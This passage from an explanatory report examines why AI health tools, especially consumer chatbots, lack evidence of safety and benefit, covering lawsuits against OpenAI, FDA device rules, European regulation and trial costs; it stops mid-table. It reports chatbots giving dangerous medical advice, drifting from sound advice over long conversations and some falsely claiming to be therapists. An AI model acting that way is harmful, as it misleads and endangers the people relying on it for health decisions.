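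These suits describe advice that went on for weeks or months, which neither the tests on written cases nor the UK experiment covered. Wan asked ChatGPT at least 158 times about her concerns with coming off the drug, according to New York Times reporting that WPXI cites. The chatbot only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. A model could pass every one-reply test and still fail this way, by abandoning sound advice as a conversation goes on.

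### The states' suits

State governments have sued OpenAI on different grounds. Florida sued first, in June, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On October 14, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a suit with her counterparts from Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana are also suing, according to NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *Iowa, Seven Other States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Iowa alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT was safe for people aged 13 and over.

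These suits rely on consumer protection laws, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*), so the central question is what OpenAI told the public. Medical advice is only one of the complaints, along with self-harm, violence and emotional dependence.

*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the Iowa petition cites suits that families had already filed, including one over a teenager's fatal drug combination. A count of lawsuits could therefore easily include the same death several times, so legal action by eight more states does not provide eight more pieces of evidence about harm.

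At the announcement, Bird objected to Altman's recent remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of the technology. Whether that trade is reasonable depends on the number of harms and benefits, neither of which can be determined from lawsuits.

### Why cases don't give a rate

Working out how often a harm happens requires the number of people harmed and the number exposed, and both are missing for chatbots. OpenAI knows roughly how many people ask about health, but nobody knows how many ask about stopping a medicine or how many of those then stop.

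Suppose a chatbot seriously harms, in a year, one in a million of the 200 million people who ask it about health each week. That would be 200 people, or 20,000 if the rate were a hundred times higher. A handful of published cases and lawsuits is compatible with either number, because most of the people harmed would never appear in a case report or lawsuit.

Whether a case becomes known depends largely on luck. The man with bromism had an unusual laboratory result, his doctors recognized an illness that had become rare, and he recovered enough to explain what he had done. If he had died at home, or had eaten something harder to measure, nobody would have connected the chatbot with his illness. Wan's parents had her messages and found lawyers. If a chatbot mistook someone's cancer for a strained muscle, that person might see a doctor four months later and never mention the chatbot.

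Coincidence, on the other hand, can make chatbots look more harmful than they are. With 200 million people asking about health every week, many will fall ill or die soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. Even if only three in 1,000 of them died each year, more than 11,000 would die each week. A death after a conversation is therefore no evidence against the chatbot unless there is a plausible link between the advice and the cause. The bromide case has such a link, as do the cases of Winters and Wan if the allegations are true.

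Reports of benefit have the same faults. In 2023, the US program Today reported on a boy called Alex, who had seen 17 doctors over three years without getting an explanation for his chronic pain. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue abnormally anchors the spinal cord. A neurosurgeon confirmed it. The case shows that a chatbot can suggest a diagnosis that doctors have missed. But the mother had scan results to enter and a surgeon to check the answer, and many people at home have neither. Television is also unlikely to cover parents who went from one specialist to another because of a wrong suggestion.

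Small benefits leave even less trace. If a chatbot persuades a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, his hospital record will show that he arrived by ambulance but may not mention the chatbot. If it reassures a woman that her bruise is harmless, there may be no record at all. Lawsuits concentrate on bad outcomes, so the public record could look alarming even if chatbots did more good than harm overall. It could also look mild while they did serious damage that nobody had traced to them.

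### How hospitals and device makers report harm

Hospitals and makers of medical devices have organized ways to collect such cases, although these also miss a great deal.

| | Hospital incident system | FDA device database | General chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Staff | Manufacturers and hospitals must; clinicians and patients may | A doctor, relative, journalist or lawyer who happens to notice |
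| People exposed | The hospital knows who its patients are | Usually unknown | The company can count users, but not who acted on the advice |
| Main weakness | Staff leave out most harm | Reports are incomplete and often unverified | Most cases have no professional witness |

A hospital nurse who gives the wrong dose, or sees a colleague do so, can file a report for managers to investigate. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), US government inspectors reviewed the care of a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, to find out who had been harmed. They then checked whether those events were in the hospitals' reporting systems. Staff had reported only about 14% of them, often because they did not think the event was something to report.

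The inspectors could calculate that 14% only because they had counted the harm independently, from records that covered everyone in the sample. No such records exist for chatbots used at home, so the share of harm that reaches a journal or a court might be 14% or a tiny fraction of 1%.

The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device. The FDA warns against using it to calculate how often a device causes harm, since many events go unreported, reports can be wrong, and nobody knows how many people used the device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports linked to about 950 devices that contain AI, and concluded that the system is not good enough to judge whether those devices are safe and effective. The system works best when a device visibly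 breaks, which doesn't happen when software misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients than in another.

The maker of a cleared device, such as the Apple Watch's alert software, must report a serious injury once it learns that the device may have contributed, and the report goes into MAUDE. General chatbots have no equivalent. A doctor who sees a patient like the man with bromism can write a case report, but the one about him took three authors and a journal willing to publish it.

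## Rules that demand evidence from some tools and not others

Apple must report injuries and OpenAI does not have to, because US law treats the Apple Watch's alert software as a medical device and the FDA has not treated ChatGPT as one. This distinction also largely decides whether a company has to produce evidence before it sells a tool.

### How US law defines a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition does not depend on who uses the product, so software for patients at home can be a device, just as software for radiologists can. Being able to recognize a heart attack would not by itself make a general chatbot a device.

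The FDA determines a product's intended use from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, and it can also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it. A disclaimer helps a company but isn't decisive, so a company that advertises an app for finding skin cancer can't escape the rules by adding in small print that the app does not diagnose.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took five kinds of software out of the definition. Three of them mostly concern hospitals: administrative software such as billing and scheduling programs, electronic patient records, and programs that only store, transfer or display data. The Act also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. Finally, it excluded some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient's care. The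 FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and a program must meet all of them to be exempt:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

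The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device because they are not health care professionals. A program that lists three possible causes of a cough can be exempt when a doctor uses it but count as a device when a patient does. On paper, the law is stricter with patient-facing tools, which makes sense because people without medical training often fail to recognize a bad answer.

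The FDA can also announce that it does not intend to enforce its rules for certain products, even if they meet the definition of a device. This is called *enforcement discretion*. Patient-facing tools depend heavily on such policies, which are spread across several documents. The FDA's 2019 draft guidance on decision support considered patients and caregivers as well as professionals, but the final version dealt largely with software for professionals, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

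### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision support. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They add that the FDA did not ask for public comments first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding.

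The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) defines a *general wellness product* as a low-risk product that its maker intends only for general wellness, such as better sleep, fitness or relaxation. The maker may mention a chronic disease, but only to describe the benefits of a healthy lifestyle. An app qualifies if it tracks sleep and exercise because this "may help living well with anxiety", but not if it claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA does not intend to examine products that qualify, or to check whether their makers report injuries. The FDA warns that qualifying does not show that a product is safe or effective.

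The main change concerns sensors. In July 2025 the FDA had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, because it considered the band's blood pressure feature an unauthorized device. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the new policy expressly covers wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability without piercing the skin. The maker must offer the readings for wellness only. If they look like those a clinic would use, the maker must have validated them, but its own tests can be enough and it doesn't have to send the test results to the FDA.

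A wellness product may suggest seeing a health professional, but it cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend a treatment. These limits give makers a reason to keep their claims vague. A watch that warns of possible high blood pressure is a medical device, and its maker has to show the FDA how often the warning is right. A watch that shows a blood pressure estimate and suggests a check-up may need no review, although its owner could easily conclude that their blood pressure may be high.

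The FDA eased its oversight of clinicians' tools in a different way. It used to treat software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

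Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much this matters. According to the National Law Review, the FDA loosened positions it had firmly defended a year earlier. Honigman argues in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that neither document is a wholesale revision. The four conditions come from the Cures Act, and FDA staff told companies in March that the conditions had not changed, according to the transcript in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that recommends care to patients gained nothing from either document unless its maker could present it as a wellness product.

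The day after the two revisions, the FDA also withdrew its clinical evaluation guidance, which explained how to show that medical software works, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports. Yet the decision support guidance that the FDA reissued on January 29 still lists the international version of that document among the policies the agency intends to follow. A small company could reasonably be confused about what evidence it needs.

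### Three products under these rules

A smartwatch alert for atrial fibrillation counts as a medical device because it analyzes a signal from the body to detect a disease. It can't qualify as a wellness product or use the decision support exemption, which excludes both signal analysis and advice to patients. Apple got FDA authorization for its alert in 2018 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Apple had to provide evidence that the alerts matched heart recordings and that ordinary people could understand and use them, but not that the alerts prevented strokes.

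The hardest case is a chatbot whose maker says it does not diagnose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health with a statement that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If that statement describes its intended use, OpenAI does not need FDA review or have to give the agency evidence. But people ask the product about symptoms, and it tells some of them to go to an emergency department. The FDA could argue that this is a recommendation to a patient, and therefore a device function. It has not done so yet, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside its purview. OpenAI would have a much weaker case for avoiding review if it advertised the same software as a way to decide whether chest pain is an emergency.

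A hospital sepsis alert is not exempt from FDA regulation just because it goes to a nurse or doctor. Sepsis is urgent, and the FDA thinks a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also considers automation bias worse when time is short. For the same reasons, the FDA does not intend to regulate certain programs that predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but does regulate a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alert that analyzes continuous readings from a monitor would also fail the exemption's condition on signals.

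As early as 2022, the news site STAT reported that the FDA wanted to regulate sepsis warnings as devices, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). In 2024 the agency authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the company Prenosis, after studies of how well its scores identified patients who had sepsis or would soon develop it. But many hospitals use alerts that came with their record systems or that their own staff built, and the FDA has not reviewed all of these.

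| Product | Status in the US | Evidence the FDA asks for before sale | What the maker need not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch alert for atrial fibrillation | Device | Accuracy against heart recordings; tests with ordinary users | Fewer strokes |
| General chatbot that says it does not diagnose | Not treated as a device | None | Accuracy, safety or better health |
| Sepsis alert sold to hospitals | Device, although the FDA has not reviewed every alert in use | Accuracy in identifying sepsis | Fewer deaths |

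### Why clearance seldom requires proof of better health

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new program for reading mammograms can qualify by performing about as well as an older one, even if neither has been shown to save lives.

The FDA also judges a device against its maker's claims. Software that is claimed to detect signs of atrial fibrillation counts as effective if it detects them. A claim that it prevents strokes would need a trial like LOOP, which followed thousands of people for years and still had an uncertain result.

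This approach is defensible because a test can be accurate and useful even if patients' health depends on treatments its maker does not control, and requiring outcome trials would keep accurate tests off the market for years. But companies get little from the FDA for doing more than it requires, which helps explain why so few authorized devices have data from randomized trials.

Treatment apps are different because they claim to change symptoms. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app (not a chatbot) for schizophrenia symptoms such as lack of motivation, after a randomized trial against a control app. A company that wanted to sell a therapy chatbot as a treatment for depression would probably need a similar trial, which is one reason to call it a wellness product instead.

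### Generative AI since the November 2025 meeting

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to an article on Mondaq, the FDA had by then authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for a mental health condition. Experts at the meeting worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support, and one said some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

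Little followed on mental health specifically. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 FDA-authorized AI devices in late September 2026. None was a generative AI product for mental health, and Moen found no guidance or second meeting on the subject. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's device center says it is preparing guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. The FDA also told the outlet that it had not authorized any generative AI device.

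In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on all generative AI devices. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients could count as riskier than functions for professionals because patients may not recognize a mistake.

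The paper suggests testing the software in two steps before sale. Standard tests would measure its knowledge, safety and communication, and a further evaluation would check how it performs in real or realistic conditions. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case, which would be a serious weakness for patient-facing tools. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do with the same chatbots. A tool could pass both steps without anyone finding that its users leave out their most important symptoms.

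The FDA's discussion paper has no immediate effect. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper does not propose any change of policy. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI tools are devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

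A pilot program called TEMPO already lets some companies sell their tools without prior authorization and collect evidence afterwards from ordinary use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Data from ordinary use could reveal problems that a six-week trial would miss, but without a comparison group they can't show whether users would have improved anyway.

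### False claims and privacy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices whether or not a product is a medical device. It requires companies to have sound scientific evidence for a health claim before they make it. In 2015 the FTC acted against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that claimed to detect melanoma from phone photographs, because the marketers lacked such evidence.

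The FTC demands evidence only for what a company says about its product. It can punish a company for claiming without evidence that its app finds cancer, but it has much less basis to act against one that promises only information and a friendly conversation. It also generally acts after people have started using the product.

Much of the FTC's other work on health apps concerns privacy. In 2023 the online counseling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' sensitive data with advertisers. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Such an order can reveal unpublished tests, but it does not require a company to run new ones.

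### State laws on therapy chatbots

Some states regulate AI in mental health care more strictly. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI and licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The same year, Nevada banned companies from presenting AI as a provider of mental health care.

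Bans of this kind protect people from untested chatbots, but they also block well-tested ones. A company could not win permission to offer AI therapy in Illinois even if it had run an excellent trial. It could still offer a general companion chatbot where people confide the same problems, since the ban applies to therapy.

Utah's 2025 law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts the sale of users' data. Companies get some legal protection if they file a written policy that covers matters such as testing before and after release. Of the three laws, Utah's gives companies the clearest reason to test their chatbots, though it does not require a randomized trial.

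### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union (EU) also regulates software based on the maker's intended purpose, and its Medical Device Regulation excludes lifestyle and well-being software, so a chatbot that makes no medical claims can avoid the rules there too. EU and US rules differ more on tools for clinicians, because the EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a review by an independent body, even if a doctor can check its advice. The maker must evaluate the clinical evidence, but can often rely on accuracy data and earlier research instead of a new trial.

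The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight for devices that need such a review. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. The Act also classes emergency triage systems as high-risk. Since August 2, 2026, general chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but this does not show how good the advice is.

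In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also classifies software by its intended purpose, and much medical software falls in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. The health service then applies its own standards. In its evidence framework, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence asks for stronger evidence for tools with a larger role in diagnosis or treatment, and NHS buyers check a product's clinical safety, data protection and security.

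These standards affect companies that want the NHS to buy or recommend their product, including makers of patient-facing tools, but not apps that people download at home. In Britain, the evidence a company needs therefore depends less on whether a patient or a doctor uses the tool than on whether the NHS is the customer.

### Whether light rules explain the missing studies

Supporters of light regulation argue that it gets useful tools to people sooner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) tells the FDA that generative AI could expand care in underserved communities, and that badly judged rules could delay access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so it has an interest in the outcome. But Jorge Nieva, a doctor quoted in Pratt's *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (2026),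 sees no need for federal regulation of simple products such as fitness trackers and apps for relaxation and sleep.

The argument for exempting tools from evidence requirements is convincing for a step counter, which can do little harm if it is wrong. For a chatbot, it depends on what people would do without one. Some users can't afford a doctor, and a strict rule might lead companies to block health questions altogether. By the end of a three-year trial, the company would probably also have replaced the model being tested.

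Critics answer that without a legal requirement, companies lose their main reason to run a study. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while companies wait for clearer rules. The glucose sensor company Dexcom added personalized wellness advice to its over-the-counter sensor and said that the feature needed no FDA submission. The rules may also discourage good studies, because if a trial shows that a wellness chatbot relieves depression, its maker can't advertise the chatbot as a treatment without turning it into a medical device.

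If legal requirements alone explained the gap, provider-side tools exempt from them should be as poorly studied as consumer chatbots. Some are; for example, researchers have seldom studied how billing and scheduling programs affect health.

Regulation does not explain the evidence on decision support so well. A tool like AI Consult might well be exempt from regulation in the US because clinicians can check its advice, yet it went through a large randomized trial. The San Diego hospitals studied their sepsis alert's effect on deaths, although the FDA would have accepted evidence of accuracy alone. Therapy chatbots are an exception among patient-facing tools, since university researchers and companies have run trials that no regulator required.

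So light rules explain only part of the gap. A legal requirement guarantees that someone tests a tool before sale, usually for accuracy, while an exempt tool is tested only if someone chooses to test it. Hospitals and clinics can make that choice because they have patient records, staff who can run a study and doctors who may refuse to use a tool they don't trust. A person using a general chatbot has none of these, so an exemption is likely to reduce the evidence on patients' tools more than the evidence on clinicians' tools.

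## Costs, data and incentives

Where the law does not require a study, somebody has to want one, pay for it and be able to run it. Researchers offer several practical reasons why this happens less often for patients' tools. Hospital scheduling and billing software is a good test of these reasons, because hospitals keep records on the patients it affects and employ professionals to buy it, yet hardly anyone has studied its effects on health. Reasons that apply only to phone apps therefore cannot fully explain why some tools are studied less.

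### Finding out what happened next

The San Diego hospitals could use their records of patient deaths to study whether their sepsis alert saved lives. The maker of a symptom app knows what people typed and whether they opened the app again. If a user saw a doctor the next day, the doctor's clinic has the record, and if the user got better at home, there is no record. Angus and colleagues note that most consumer tools have no connection to the health care system. Outside researchers usually have even less data, because the company also holds the conversations.

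A company can survey its users, but few reply. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) describes a survey about Ash, a chatbot for mental well-being. The researchers emailed 5,879 regular users and 15,270 people who had signed up but barely used it. Only 4.5% of the regular users finished the survey. Among the others, 0.7% did, even after the researchers offered them $10 each. Any comparison between the two groups therefore depends on who chose to respond.

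Hospital studies have the same trouble with surveys, but they don't have to rely on them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment with AI advice at a hospital's outpatient clinics. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, but the hospital's data showed what doctors decided, how much treatment they gave and what it cost.

A patient-facing tool can have access to records too. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied the symptom checker Ada inside the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private hospital network. People said where they planned to seek care, answered Ada's questions, read its report and stated their plan again. The researchers then searched CUF's records for a visit within 14 days and emailed anyone who had none.

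| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Invited | 33,746 |
| Agreed to take part | 20,387 |
| Gave their first plan and finished the symptom check | 16,159 |
| Gave their second plan | 4,812 |
| Shared the report with CUF and joined the study | 1,470 |
| Researchers found out what they did | 721 |

Of the 721, 529 came from records and the rest from email replies. Among 382 people whose cases doctors could judge, 29.8% had planned the right level of care and 64.4% ended up getting it. Ada may not have caused all of this improvement. In a slightly smaller group whose plans were recorded both before and after the report, the share with a suitable plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%, so most of the improvement came later, once the app had offered people appointments to book. The study also had no comparison group, and the doctors could not judge the 50 people who stayed at home, whom under-triage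 would hurt, because there were no notes to read.

Missing data is a weaker excuse for the largest companies than it used to be. OpenAI now invites people to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, so for some users it could hold both the advice they received and a partial record of their health afterwards.

### How many people a trial needs

Serious harm is rare, so a trial needs many people to detect a change in it. Suppose that 2.0% of people have a bad outcome without a tool, about the rate of treatment failure in the Kenyan trial, and that the tool cuts this to 1.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there (5% significance). The calculation below gives the number of people needed in each group.

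1. Multiply each rate by one minus itself and add the results: 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.0344.
2. Divide by the square of the difference between the rates: 0.0344 ÷ 0.005² = 1,375.
3. Multiply by 7.85, the figure that goes with 80% power and 5% significance: about 10,800.

The trial therefore needs about 21,600 people whose outcomes are known. The number to randomize depends on how many of them report back.

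| Study that supplies the follow-up rate | Share followed up | People to randomize |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Kenya, 14 days | 99% | 22,000 |
| Mental health app for US students, six weeks | 72% | 30,000 |
| Stop-smoking app, one month | 8.2% | 260,000 |
| Stop-smoking app, three months | 2.9% | 740,000 |
| Google's visit-preparation chatbot, 14 days | 1.6% | 1.35 million |

The students come from *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which recruited them through psychology courses and a university research system. The smokers come from *Association of Spontaneous and Induced Self-Affirmation With Smoking Cessation*, which allowed for 90% of users dropping out and lost more than that. The last row uses the follow-up rate from the trial by Tan and colleagues.

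Randomizing 1.35 million people would not make the trial reliable, because differences in who answers the survey could bias the result. Suppose the tool has no effect and 2.0% of people in both groups have a bad outcome, but in one group those people are 30% more likely than everyone else to answer the survey. The survey would then show a rate of 2.6% in that group and 2.0% in the other, a false difference larger than the real one the trial was designed to find.

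A better trial would randomize 22,000 people and follow them up as the Kenyan team did. If follow-up cost $100 a person, which is only a guess, the total would be about $2.2 million. Angus and colleagues put the market for health apps at more than $70 billion a year. The industry could easily afford such a trial, but a small app maker probably could not.

Trials can be much smaller when the outcome is common. Most people with depression have symptoms that a questionnaire can score, so nearly everyone in a trial adds information. Trials of therapy chatbots have found an average benefit for depression of 0.40 of a standard deviation, which researchers can detect with only about 100 people per group. This is probably why therapy chatbots have more trials than symptom chatbots. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026), three economists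 randomized 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress and followed them for six months. The need for large trials therefore explains the lack of evidence on missed heart attacks, but not why so few of the thousands of apps for sleep, pain or mood have been tested in a trial.

### Models that change before the results appear

Bean and colleagues ran their experiment from August to October 2024. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), a journal had published the results by February 10, 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the three models in the experiment, from ChatGPT on February 13.

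Most of that time came after the experiment. Data collection took about three months, and publication took another 16. The Portuguese study has a similar history. Enrollment ended in October 2024, and the journal received the paper in July 2025 and published it in March 2026. Trials take a long time to run, but in both cases a faster route from the last participant to publication would have saved more than a year.

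Retired models are a common problem in medical research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) matched 8,931 mentions of language models in papers with the dates when companies withdrew them. In 42% of cases, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it came out after its retirement.

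Randomized trials lag further behind model releases than other studies do. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time between a model's release and the publication of a study about it. The median was 21 months for randomized trials and three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Half of the trials did not identify the model version they had tested.

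One analysis attributes the use of outdated models in trials more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. Of the randomized trials that named a model, 62% had tested one from a family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. But a trial can start with a current model and take so long that the developer abandons the model before publication, and the trial then counts as having chosen an old one. The comparison within families still in development also included only 22 trials.

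Tools for patients and tools for clinicians run on the same AI models, so the fast turnover of those models can't explain why patients' tools are studied less. AI Consult, a tool for clinicians, went through a large trial despite that turnover.

One proposed way to keep up is a *platform trial*, which continues under one set of rules as treatments join and leave, so a new version of a chatbot could enter without a new trial. Angus and colleagues think that such trials, and trials run inside electronic health records, could be faster and cheaper. Both kinds still need ongoing funding.

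*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE that reuses data from patients in earlier trials. It is for software that picks out high-risk patients for extra care, such as a scan. If the old and new versions both flag a patient, the patient would get the same care under either, so the result from the old trial can be reused. Researchers recruit mainly people whom only the new version flags. In simulated trials of breast screening, this cut enrollment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. The saving depends on how many patients both versions flag. Two sepsis models shared 65% of their highest-risk patients, while two mammogram models trained for different purposes shared only 2.5%.

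BRIDGE would be hard to apply to a chatbot that patients use at home, because two versions of the chatbot rarely give the same reply, and a small change in wording could alter what the patient does. There is also usually no earlier trial to reuse.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) reports another idea from a November 2025 workshop of hospitals, insurers, developers and officials. A regulator or buyer would test a company's software against a principle such as "safe medication adjustment", and the company would then only have to show that later versions still met it. This suits software that adjusts doses by a fixed method. For a symptom chatbot, this test would show that a new version still gives good advice, but not that people still understand the advice.

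The quickest method is to randomize users inside the product. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose developers randomly assigned each new user to one of two versions and counted the messages they sent over 14 days. The groups had 14,961 and 15,038 users, each more than the 10,800 in the calculation above. No users were lost to follow-up, because those who sent no messages counted as zero. A comparison of this size is therefore feasible for a product in ordinary use, but the developers measured engagement, which their system records, and not the health of the mothers or babies.

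### What buyers ask to see

Hospitals pay for their software and are accountable for the results, so they can demand evidence before buying. Angus and colleagues think hospitals have been slow to adopt clinical AI outside imaging and record systems mainly because they doubt it is worth the cost. A person who downloads a free app risks only a few minutes, so they have less reason to demand evidence, and they can't easily judge a clinical study.

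The makers of consumer tools therefore measure what keeps their business going. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* covers 393,969 members of the meditation service Headspace who used its chatbot. After an update, the share who came back for a second session within a week rose from 28.5% to 50.8%, and positive ratings of conversations rose from 90.4% to 93.5%. These figures measure use and satisfaction, not whether users felt less depressed.

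Buyers of patients' tools can also ask for more evidence. Germany's DiGA scheme pays for some health apps provisionally while their makers collect data, but it expects evidence that meets the standard of a randomized trial, according to Behavioral Health Tech. Developers of free apps lack this financial incentive to run trials.

Yet a large buyer does not guarantee good evidence. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* discusses a £10 billion technology program for the English health service, whose expected gains come largely from an AI triage tool in the NHS App and software that listens to consultations. It points out that the health service expects randomized trials before widely adopting a new medicine but has no such system for AI.

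The same pattern appears in hospital operations software, even though its buyers are professionals. Angus and colleagues report that sellers routinely rely on customer testimonials and on claims that blend efficiency with quality of care. A hospital that buys billing software wants to know whether it will bring in more money, and the maker can show that without measuring patients' health. Buyers therefore get evidence mostly about the results they are paying for.

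### Whose job it is, and who pays

Angus and colleagues could not identify anyone with clear responsibility for measuring health effects. Developers test what the FDA requires or what they claim, which doesn't have to include effects on health. Hospitals may want to run their own evaluations, but many lack the money or staff. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said he does not believe any US health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. When a patient uses a chatbot at home, no hospital oversees it.

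A company also has little to gain from volunteering to run a trial. It would pay the whole cost, but a good result for one general chatbot would probably make people trust its competitors too, while a bad result would hurt only the company that ran the trial.

Governments fund some of the research. Germany's research ministry paid for the Portuguese study of Ada. In January 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, announced a program to develop an AI agent that gives heart patients specialist care at any hour. PHTI reports that the program aims to win the first FDA authorization for such a product, so the developers will have to produce some evidence. The NHS program is far larger, but most of the benefits it promises come from putting tools into use. Angus and colleagues describe government grants for evaluation as far from comprehensive.

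An earlier US program has been proposed as a model. The government spent $35 billion to encourage the use of electronic health records, and more than 97% of health care systems had them within a decade. Similar payments could help hospitals share data and test the tools they buy, but would do much less for an app that never connects to a hospital.

Academic researchers who test these tools often depend on a company to supply them. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* describes a trial in which an AI system phoned heart patients between appointments. The trial recruited only 27% of the people it needed, because of problems connected with the acquisition of its technology partner, and found no significant difference in its main outcome. Trials can also run short of money, as the Wysa trial in London nearly did. Still, university teams ran the Therabot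 trial and the one in Mexico although nobody had made them responsible for doing so, which suggests that a lack of assigned responsibility makes trials rare but does not prevent them.

### What exactly to test

A drug trial tests a fixed dose for a stated illness, but a general chatbot isn't made for one illness, and its effect depends on what people ask, how well they use it and which settings they choose. Angus and colleagues add that any evaluation also has to cover the interface and the training people get, since a poor design can make good software work badly. Testing every reasonable use of one chatbot might take dozens of trials. Its maker can also deny that the chatbot was intended for any particular use.

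This makes it hard to judge ChatGPT as a whole, but researchers can test one use at a time. Kuta and colleagues did so when they compared ChatGPT with a therapy app. Another team could test how it answers questions about new chest pain or stopping a medicine, which are common and dangerous. Narrow apps such as SkinVision, which only rates moles, also lack good evidence.

### Which explanations also fit hospital software

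The table ranks the explanations by how well they account for the neglect of hospital operations tools as well as consumer tools.

| Explanation | How it applies to operations tools | Fit |
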